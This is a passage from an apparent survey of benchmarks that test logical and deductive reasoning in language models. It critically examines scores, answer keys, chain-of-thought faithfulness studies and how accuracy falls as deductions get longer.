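The gap between right and wrong options has another possible explanation. All the subquestions on a passage have the same list of reasons as answer choices, and the reason for the right option may simply be the most convincing statement on the list. Suppose a model chose that reason 31% of the time regardless of the subquestion, and otherwise answered with 83% accuracy on both kinds of subquestion. It would score 88% on right options and 57% on wrong ones, as InstructGPT did. Such a model would often ignore the subquestion, but it would understand why options are wrong as well as it understands why they are right.

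The subquestions also depend little on the passage. When Kawabata and Sugawara removed it, InstructGPT's accuracy on the main questions fell by about 30 points, to 42.5%, but its accuracy on the subquestions, with five of them as examples, stayed at about 70%. Shared wording may explain this. In the family item, one subquestion and only one of the reasons contain the words "no longer traditional", so a model could match the two without knowing what Trisha or Jerod said. RULE therefore partly tests whether a model can pair a reason with an option, which is easier than judging whether the reason is sound.

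Some of the workers' reasons aren't sound. The argument in one passage is that the EZ Corporation could raise its profits by holding more staff parties, because companies that hold frequent social events make higher profits on average. The test-taker has to weaken this argument, and one distractor is that such events leave employees less time for their duties. The worker rejected it because social events can re-energise employees, as a lunch break does. A better reason is that the companies with frequent events made higher profits despite any lost time. Kawabata and Sugawara compared 50 of the workers' reasons with InstructGPT's and preferred the workers' in 35 cases. They found five of the workers' reasons unsatisfactory, which suggests that about 10% of the whole set may be poor.

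InstructGPT answered a main question and all its subquestions correctly only 18.2% of the time, but this mostly follows from its accuracy on each type of question and is not a separate sign of inconsistency. It answered 71.8% of main questions and 65.3% of subquestions correctly, and there are about 3.2 subquestions per main question. If its mistakes were independent, it would get everything right about 0.718 × 0.653^3.18, or 18.5%, of the time. The same calculation for people gives 50%, close to their observed 52.9%.

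InstructGPT did no better on subquestions when it had answered the main question correctly. It scored 64.1% on those subquestions, compared with 65.3% on all subquestions. If it had answered the main questions by working through the reasons, it should have scored higher on the subquestions for the ones it got right. Either it used some other method, or the subquestions measure a different skill.

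The human scores are also inflated. Each is based on the majority vote of three people, which removes many individual mistakes, and Kawabata and Sugawara had already discarded subquestions that other workers couldn't answer. Even so, people got at least one subquestion wrong on nearly half of the items. They still chose the right option 91.5% of the time, so they evidently didn't need to get every subquestion right to choose it.

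The exam also doesn't require test takers to refute the wrong options, only to choose the best one. Someone who sees that careful driving explains both headlights statistics can choose that answer even if they couldn't say exactly what is wrong with the option about poor visibility. On a deductive question such as the football one, a reader can derive the answer from the rules without looking at the other options. RULE is therefore good evidence that older models were poor at explaining why options are wrong, but weaker evidence that they chose their answers badly.

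### Newer models and distractors

InstructGPT, Flan-UL2 and LLaMA 2 predate reasoning models, so their results are weak evidence about models that score 96% on ReClor. Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, ran a similar test on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and others. Their questions come from five English-language exams and include critical reasoning questions from the GMAT, which is also one of ReClor's sources. They gave the models wrong options, each with a rationale, and asked whether to accept or reject each one. They report that GPT-5 and Claude did notably worse at this than at solving the problems.

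Their other scores make this result hard to rely on. GPT-5 got between 57% and 71% of the GMAT critical reasoning questions right, depending on the prompt, and the much older GPT-4V got between 62% and 78%. Yet in Ku's study, GPT-5 got 99% of similar LSAT questions right. Such a large difference suggests a problem with the prompts, the scoring or the answer key, which could have affected the distractor test too.

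### Drawing the argument

*MetaLogic* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published a year before RULE, had models draw a graph of the argument in a ReClor passage. Each point in the graph is a statement, and each link shows that one statement supports or rebuts another. In one passage, a doctor argues that obesity will decline dramatically because new drugs will curb appetite and increase metabolism. Another statement is that most people won't be able to afford the drugs. The graph has a "support" link from the drugs' effects to the predicted decline and a "rebut" link from their cost to the same prediction.

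The models also had to write each statement as a logical formula and rate its certainty on a five-level scale from impossible to necessary. Huang and colleagues collected graphs for 1,000 passages, each with its correct option added, and used 600 to train the models and 200 to test them.

The best model, built on T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, scored 94.4 out of 100 for identifying the statements but only 61.5 for the links between them. It got every link right in 28.0% of graphs and the entire graph right in 15.4%. It therefore usually identified which parts of a passage mattered, but often not how they fitted together. All the models identified "rebut" links more accurately than "support" links. According to Huang and colleagues, this is probably because words such as "however" often signal a rebuttal, in which case the models would be using a shortcut.

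The 15.4% partly reflects a very strict standard, since a single mistake in a link, formula or label makes the whole graph wrong. The annotators also disagreed about the links, with an agreement score of 42.8, where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect. Some graphs marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable readings of the argument.

### Sound steps and honest steps

Prompted language models now write out reasons without a special test, so researchers can examine these reasons instead. The reasoning is valid if each step follows from what came before. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines reasoning as faithful if the written steps correspond to how the model reached its answer. A model could pick an option because of its wording and then write a flawless proof, so its reasoning would be valid but unfaithful. Faithful reasoning could also be invalid,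 for example if the model confused "only if" with "if", wrote that down and answered accordingly.

Validity is easier to check. For example, Ku graded a small model's reasoning traces against official LSAT explanations and found much better reasoning behind right answers than behind wrong ones.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge the faithfulness of more than 1,000 written answers by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions included 100 that they attribute to LogiQA. Across all four subject areas, the experts judged the reasoning unfaithful in 185 of 790 correct answers, or 23%. On the LogiQA questions, the rate was 18% for easy ones and 38% for hard ones. Another 73 LogiQA answers were wrong but judged faithful, because the experts thought the model had openly shown its mistaken reasoning.

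The experts could see only the text, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps or contradictions. One of the most common signs was an answer that explained the chosen option at length and neglected the others. But an explanation that leaves out the other options is faithful if the model never considered them. The ratings may therefore measure completeness more than faithfulness. The questions are also in some doubt, because the example that Shen and colleagues print under the logic heading is a trivia question about a New Yorker called Bernie, with five options and no passage, unlike anything in LogiQA.

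Shen and colleagues compared the experts' judgements with a test that added mistakes to the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. On the LogiQA questions, the test scored between 37 and 48 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, depending on the model, while random labels scored between 25 and 37. A language model that read the text and judged its faithfulness scored between 55 and 78. This closer agreement is to be expected, because the experts and the language model were both reading the text.

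### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Experiments that alter a model's reasoning give better evidence of what causes its answer. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems that all of them could solve. They stopped each model partway through its reasoning, inserted text such as a wrong step, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and let it continue. The 326 logic problems came from another benchmark, but some require working out the order of seven objects, much like an LSAT ordering game.

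The models usually recovered and gave the right answer, so the answer seldom depended on any one step. They often recovered by writing phrases of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and then reworking the problem. Their traces sometimes more than tripled in length. Rewording the trace without changing its content removed many of these phrases and lowered accuracy, which suggests that the models were still using what they had written.

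Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted individual reasoning steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. On grammatical, logical and arithmetic tasks, steps in roughly the last 15% to 30% of the reasoning had little or negative effect. Those steps may come after the model's answer is already fixed.

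The type of training seems to affect how much a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), fewer than 18% of the steps written by general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 were necessary for the answer. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. However, when Grok-4 had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, its steps mattered even less in its reasoning mode than in its ordinary mode. The tasks named also include arithmetic and medical questions, which a model may be able to answer immediately, so the percentages could be quite different for logic games.

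In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of five small open models as they answered questions from LogiQA and three other benchmarks. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into features, which they treat as concepts. When they removed the features that both answers shared, the model became less likely to give its direct answer. Removing the same number of other features had almost no effect.

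They conclude that the shared concepts help cause the answer, although the written reasoning doesn't always mention them. But they measured the features at the point where the model gives its answer, and only on questions where the two answers agreed, so some of the shared features may just represent the chosen letter. This selection also excludes the cases where writing out the reasoning mattered most, because it changed the answer.

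Turning off a model's thinking trace can show where the trace affects the answer. On 633 older LSAT logical reasoning questions, Ku found that GPT-5 answered 26 correctly only with thinking on and two correctly only with it off. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 28 and three. These splits are too uneven to be chance, so the trace probably did produce the right answer on a few per cent of the questions. On about 95%, the result was the same either way, so even a sound trace may not have led to the answer.

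Reasoning traces probably matter much more on AR-LSAT's logic games, where reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored near chance on them, which suggests that few models could answer correctly without first working through the rules.

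## Deduction tested apart from other kinds of reasoning

A single accuracy figure for ReClor or LogiQA averages over questions that need different kinds of reasoning. To measure deduction specifically, researchers can score the deductive questions separately or write new questions that require only deduction.

### The deductive share of each benchmark

Two of ReClor's 17 question types are plainly deductive: implication (4.6% of the test) and sufficient assumption (3.0%), which asks for a statement that would make an argument valid. Together they make up 76 of the 1,000 test questions.

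It is debatable whether necessary-assumption questions (11.4%) test deduction. They ask for a claim that has to be true for the argument to work, and a reader can check an option by supposing it is false and seeing whether the argument fails. This check is deductive if the argument is, but if the argument only makes its conclusion likely, the reader has to judge how much supposing the option false weakens it.

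Flaw questions (11.7%) sometimes require deduction too. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the premise is that if laws are meant to make people happy, we have a basis for criticising them. The conclusion is that if laws are not meant for this, we have no such basis. The correct answer is that the argument treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one, the same confusion of "if" and "only if" that can lead to a wrong answer on the football question. Other flaws, such as inferring a cause from a correlation, are not mistakes in deduction.

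This sorting is a matter of judgement, and ReClor's deductive share could be anywhere from 8% on a strict reading to about 30% on a generous one. Most of the remaining questions require test-takers to evaluate an argument, describe it or explain a puzzling fact.

Even Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 96.6%, got 34 questions wrong. It is unlikely but possible that all 34 were among the 76 plainly deductive questions, in which case it answered only 55% of those correctly.

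Liu and colleagues claim that all five of LogiQA's reasoning types are deductive. The type labels are weak evidence for this, because the workers who labelled LogiQA 2.0 gave deductive labels to the argument question about Aristotle. AR-LSAT's logic games are the clearest example of a deductive test.

### RoBERTa's accuracy by type

In 2020, Liu and colleagues reported RoBERTa's accuracy on each type of LogiQA question.

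| Type | Share of test | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Categories ("all", "some", "no") | 30.8% | 55.00% |
| Sufficient conditions | 27.6% | 17.11% |
| Necessary conditions | 24.7% | 19.29% |
| "Either–or" | 18.5% | 22.67% |
| "Both–and" | 21.3% | 21.98% |

Only the score on categories is above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of those questions only require applying a definition, such as that of children's products, which is close to ordinary reading comprehension. RoBERTa made basic mistakes on conditionals. For example, one passage states that a dam downstream would stop salmon from swimming in Flower Bay, and that many salmon are swimming there now, but RoBERTa chose the option that there is a dam downstream.

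The scores below 25% are strange, though, because random guessing should get about 25%. There are about 240 questions on sufficient conditions, too many for a score of 17% to be bad luck.

A counting error may explain RoBERTa's low accuracy on the four weak types. Multiplying each type's share of the questions by RoBERTa's accuracy on that type and adding the results gives 35.3%, RoBERTa's overall accuracy. The sum should be higher, around 43%, because many questions belong to more than one type and a right answer should count under each. The researchers seem to have counted each question under all of its types but each right answer under only one. If so, RoBERTa's true accuracy on the four types was probably closer to chance than the table suggests.

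### Reasoning models on LogiEval

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of results by reasoning type. Its benchmark, LogiEval, contains 6,235 questions in English and Chinese from the LSAT, the GMAT, the Chinese civil service examination and several other tests. A language model proposed a reasoning type for each question, and three people reviewed it. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Grok 3.

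| Questions | Number | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,235 | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Deductive | 3,681 | 72.6% | 78.2% |
| Inductive | 1,214 | 78.6% | 85.6% |
| Abductive | 961 | 77.3% | 87.7% |
| Analogical | 379 | 83.1% | 90.5% |
| Argument analysis | 1,354 | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Syllogisms | 308 | 51.9% | 73.5% |

The last two rows are task formats rather than types of reasoning. A syllogism draws a conclusion from statements about "all", "some" or "no" members of a group. Six of the seven models scored lowest on deduction, while DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower on abduction than on deduction.

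The type of reasoning may not be the only cause. More than half of LogiEval's questions are in a third format, textual entailment, in which the test-taker judges whether a conclusion follows. If most of these count as deductive, problems with that format would lower the deduction scores. One possible problem is disagreement about what "follows" means. The annotators' instructions include an example that treats the step from "All birds fly" to "Penguins fly" as invalid. Given that penguins are birds, the step is valid, and only someone relying on knowledge of real penguins would reject the conclusion.

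The overall scores are also too close to rank the models. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest reported overall score, 81.4%, but its scores on the four types average 79.4% when weighted by the number of questions.

Grok 3 scored 52% and o4-mini 55% on syllogism questions with five options, where random guessing would score 20%. Corrected for guessing, Grok 3's score is 40%. That is poor but well above chance, although Liu and colleagues describe both models' scores as near-random.

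Their comparison with human difficulty is weaker still. They report that models were 86% accurate where only 18% of people were right, but 0% accurate where 31% or 63% of people were right, and they conclude that models reason differently from people. Each of those accuracy figures is based on seven answers. Since there were seven models, each figure may come from a single question that every model answered. If the answers were to seven separate questions, a model that is right 80% of the time would get them all wrong only about once in 78,000 attempts.

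### Hard questions chosen by a small model

Liu and colleagues also made a harder subset, LogiEval-Hard. They gave each question three times to a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and kept the 1,617 questions it got wrong at least twice. They report an average score of 38% across all models on this subset, but their table gives results for only one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 65% on argument analysis and 16% on syllogisms.

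The paper states that Gemini also failed 82.3% of the questions the small model failed, but Gemini's 38% score on this hard subset implies 62%. The 82.3% may instead be the share of Gemini's mistakes that fall in the hard subset, which is about 84% based on the published scores. By the same scores, Gemini failed only about 4% of the other questions, so the small model's failures predict Gemini's very well.

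Wrong official answers would produce the same pattern. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a small model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong every time, so the question goes into the hard subset. A larger model that reasons correctly will fail it too. Suppose 5% of LogiEval's official answers are wrong, or about 310 questions. If nearly all of these entered the subset, they would make up 19% of it.

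Gemini scored 28% on the 982 hard entailment questions, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing, since most entailment questions have three options. This means the two models tend to choose the same option marked wrong, either because they share a misunderstanding or because the option is actually right. Finding out which would require checking the questions by hand. Scores on ReClor's HARD set need similar caution because its makers also used models' failures to select the questions.

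### Passages that make no sense

Common sense can help with exam questions, so the items in *DivLogicEval* consist of unrelated statements. A program builds each item from propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

1. The program fills several logical templates, such as "if A or B, then C", with letters that stand for statements.
2. It lists possible conclusions, and a solver separates those that follow from those that do not. It drops any that follow from one statement alone, so the reader has to combine at least two.
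3. It picks four options. The task is to find the only one that follows, the only one that does not, or a missing premise.
4. It replaces the letters with unrelated English sentences, some of them from the photo-caption pairs of Bowman and colleagues. A letter that appears twice may get a different wording each time.
5. GPT-3.5 supplies the linking phrases and corrects the grammar. People reviewed its corrections in the 900 test items.

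One item, lightly reworded, has five premises:

- If people are queuing for a bus or Beck's first contribution will appear on Monday, then James and Ella killed her.
- James and Ella did not kill her.
- It took courage to arrive at this conclusion.
- If it is not true both that James and Ella killed her and that it took courage, then a man is playing the saxophone in a temple.
- Beck's contribution will not appear on Monday.

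The test-taker must choose the option least likely to be accurate. James and Ella did not kill her, so by the first premise nobody is queuing for a bus. The option "people are queuing for a bus" is therefore the correct choice because it is false.

The other three follow. The man is playing the saxophone, because the condition in the fourth premise is met. "If no man is playing, nobody is queuing" is true because nobody is queuing. "If people are queuing, someone arrived at a conclusion" is true because someone did arrive at one. GPT-4 got this item wrong because it treated the queue as a stated fact, when the passage mentions it only as a condition.

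Knowing about bus queues doesn't help with this item, but the item still tests more than logic. The original wording describes the saxophonist once as playing in a temple-like setting and once as playing an instrument inside, and the reader has to treat these as the same event.

### Results on *DivLogicEval*

Seven language models without a thinking trace scored between 30% and 34% when given no examples, slightly above the 25% chance rate. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 51%, though on only 40 questions. Four graduate students averaged 87% on 60 questions.

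The comparison favors the students in two ways. The prompt told the models to answer without explanation, so those with no thinking trace could not write out any steps, while the students could take their time. The researchers also chose students who had already scored above 80% on similar questions written in symbols.

The strange sentences explain only part of the difficulty. With the problems written as symbols, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 32% to 39%, still far below the students'. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

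The researchers also scored the models by the same rule as CircularEval, which requires a right answer under all four rotations of the options. They call this Circular and propose a gentler measure, PartialCircular:

score = (c/4) × (1 + Σ p log₄ p)

Here c is the number of right answers out of four, and p is the share of the four answers that went to each option. Suppose a model picks the right option twice and two different wrong options once each. Then c is 2, the sum is ½ × (−½) + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × (−1), or −0.75, and the score is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. If the model had spread its answers evenly over all four options, it would have scored zero.

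| Model | Accuracy | Circular | PartialCircular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32.2% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 14.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.5% | 19.2% | 26.7% |
| o1-preview | 51.3% | 27.5% | 40.3% |

Both measures penalise random guessing, but they can still reward consistency. A model that always chose the longest option, for example, would score about 25% on all three measures without reasoning. Qwen 2.5's advantage over GPT-4o on the last two may therefore reflect more consistent choices rather than better logic.

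### One rule at a time

*LogicBench* (2024) tests single inferences in ordinary English. It covers 25 patterns, including modus tollens, in which "not p" follows from "if p, then q" and "not q". Because each item starts from a known rule, the right answer doesn't depend on an examiner's opinion, and researchers can see which rules a model has trouble with, something much harder to do with exam questions.

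GPT-4 scored 90% on multiple-choice questions about propositional rules, but the wrong options were often weak. In one item, the passage is about whether Liam finished work early, and two of the three wrong options are about Sarah and Rebecca, whom the passage never mentions.

Yes-or-no questions remove that help. On propositional questions whose right answer was "yes", GPT-4 averaged 64%. It got 85% on chains of two conditionals, 59% on modus tollens and 40% on the rule that turns "if p, then q" into "not p or q". The researchers observe that the models had more trouble with rules that were longer or contained negation.

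Negation also causes trouble in the answer options. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) used questions whose options each join two answers with "and", "or" or "neither/nor". For a question about what to write with on a whiteboard, "a marker and chalk" is wrong because chalk does not work. With ordinary prompting, scores on "neither/nor" questions were 13.9 out of 100 on a common-sense test and 15.2 on a reading test. Guessing would score about 25. A model that picks options containing suitable answers would do badly on these questions, because a correct "neither/nor" option contains two unsuitable ones. When a language model judged each part separately and a program combined the judgements, the scores rose to 76.8 and 73.4, so most of the failures came from combining the parts.

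*LogicBench* also tests non-deductive reasoning. Eight of its patterns use rules with exceptions, such as "heavy blocks are normally on the table", so new facts can overturn the conclusions. Three graduate students scored 62% on these patterns in the multiple-choice version, below GPT-4's 69%, although all three scored 100% on propositional rules. Even questions built from a template can be unclear when the reasoning is not deductive.

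### What happens when logic becomes prose

Turning formulas into natural English can also make the deductions invalid. The Liam item began as a template stating that if Liam finishes his work early, he will order pizza, and that he will not order pizza. It follows that he did not finish early. GPT-3.5 then turned this into a more natural story in which Liam knows he will order pizza if he finishes early but decides against it that day. A reader could reasonably think that he finished early and changed his mind, so the conclusion no longer strictly follows.

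By contrast, people wrote FOLIO's 1,435 items by hand in fairly natural English and paired the sentences with formulas, so a program can check whether each conclusion is true, false or unknown. The check is reliable only if the formulas match the sentences, and the audit in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* found formal errors in about a tenth of the items. FOLIO's deductions are also short, with at most seven steps.

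*DivLogicEval* measured how varied the language of several tests is by counting the different words in each test set and comparing the word frequencies with those of Simple English Wikipedia. The last column is zero if the frequencies are identical.

| Test | Different words | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| RobustLR | 47 | 6.28 |
| RuleTaker | 67 | 4.29 |
| FOLIO | 1,140 | 2.77 |
| *DivLogicEval* | 6,748 | 1.87 |
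| ReClor | 7,785 | 1.44 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 13,546 | 1.32 |

RobustLR's test set has about 120,000 items that use the same 47 words. A model could do well on it and still have trouble recognising conditions in ordinary writing, where they can be expressed with "unless", "without" or "provided that". But vocabulary is a limited measure of naturalness, since *DivLogicEval* comes close to ReClor on both counts even though its passages sound unnatural.

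FOLIO's plainly worded problems are now easy for strong models. GPT-5 scored 98% on the 272 that Borah and colleagues simplified. FOLIO is harder for small models. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 66% when it wrote out its reasoning and 61% when it did not.

### Checking the proof as well as the answer

Even a formally correct answer key doesn't show how a model reached its answer. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's ProofGrid benchmark, models write proofs in a small formal language. A program checks each proof, ignores minor notation errors and reports the first real mistake.

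On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems marked only on the final answer, they scored 91%, 91.5% and 87.6% respectively. The final-answer scores hid large differences between the models, at least in how well they write proofs.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write a faulty step in a proof and then reject the same step when they see it alone. Such a model has some grasp of the rule but does not apply it reliably. But proof writing is a separate skill. They note that models often plan a proof well and then make mistakes carrying it out, so a failed proof doesn't show that a model could not have worked out the answer.

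### Longer deductions

The football question takes four steps. Even a low error rate per step matters more in longer deductions. If a model got each step right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would correctly complete four steps 96% of the time, 20 steps 82% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time.

Reasoning models do very well on simple chains. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) used chains of equivalences, in which A equals B, B equals C and so on. DeepSeek-V3.2, run as a non-reasoning model, failed when the answer needed more than one step. DeepSeek-R1's error rate stayed below 1%, though it rose with the length of the chain. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), GPT-5 scored at least 99% at every depth from 0 to 11.

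Accuracy falls on more complex problems. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six strong models at depths from 4 to 32, and all of them got worse as depth increased. At depth 28, the best of them, Qwen3.5-397B, got 40% right. With only 30 problems per depth, that figure could be off by about 18 points.

Accuracy may fall suddenly rather than gradually as problems become more complex. Zhang and colleagues gave each problem a complexity score based on its logical operators and number of steps. Accuracy held steady over a range of scores and then dropped sharply. Most of their models were small or lacked a thinking trace, but newer models show a similar drop.

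*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied depth separately from width, the number of extra "and" and "or" conditions in the rules. Language models translated each problem into English and back into logic, and a prover checked that the answer was unchanged. Accuracy fell as either depth or width increased, and also when irrelevant rules were added, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 handled these better than the other models did.

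The newest results come from *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026). Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. A rule might be that X supervises Y if Y reports to X and X is a manager. The model has to decide whether a statement can be proved from the facts and rules, so guessing gets 50%.

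Most of the eight models were near chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 performed similarly to GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, then dropped sharply and was near chance at depth 22.

These results can be consistent with GPT-5's near-perfect scores at depth 11 because depth measures only the longest chain in a problem. In the Prolog problems, most rules have two or more conditions, and each condition may need its own proof. A problem of depth 10 can therefore take far more than ten steps. The text also grows with depth, from about 130 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22.

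To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs.

| Depth | Text grows with depth | Text fixed at about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Even at depth 0, where the answer is one of the listed facts, the longer text lowered accuracy by about 14 points. With the length fixed, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered it by another 17 points. Roughly half of the fall from 99% to 70% in the original problems may therefore come from having to find facts in a longer text.

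When the models failed, they tended to answer "unprovable". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. It correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, but only 11% of the traces for those correct answers identified the missing fact. Most of its right answers apparently came from rejecting almost every statement.

The longest problems may not be a fair test of deduction. Most of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, barely enough to copy out a typical problem at depth 22. A Prolog interpreter solves even the largest in half a second, so a model that could run code might not need to work through them itself. These objections matter little for questions as short as the football one, where length is unlikely to explain a failure.

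### What formal tests leave out

Generated formal tests have guaranteed answers and unpublished questions, and they let researchers change one source of difficulty at a time. Outside knowledge seems to help less with FOLIO than with LogiQA 2.0, judging by the scores Chen and colleagues got without the premises.

But formal tests also leave out much of what examiners want to measure. A formal problem gives all the premises and the reader accepts them, whereas in the headlights question the reader has to decide which new fact would matter. According to Yu and colleagues, ReClor's mix of question types reflects the logical reasoning sections of the LSAT and the GMAT. Its small share of deductive questions is therefore about right for measuring how well a model handles the arguments that law and business schools put to their applicants, and is a weakness only if one reads a ReClor score as a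 measure of deduction.

AR-LSAT comes closest to combining deductive questions with ordinary English written by examiners. However, researchers cannot control the questions' difficulty or length, and contamination remains a risk.
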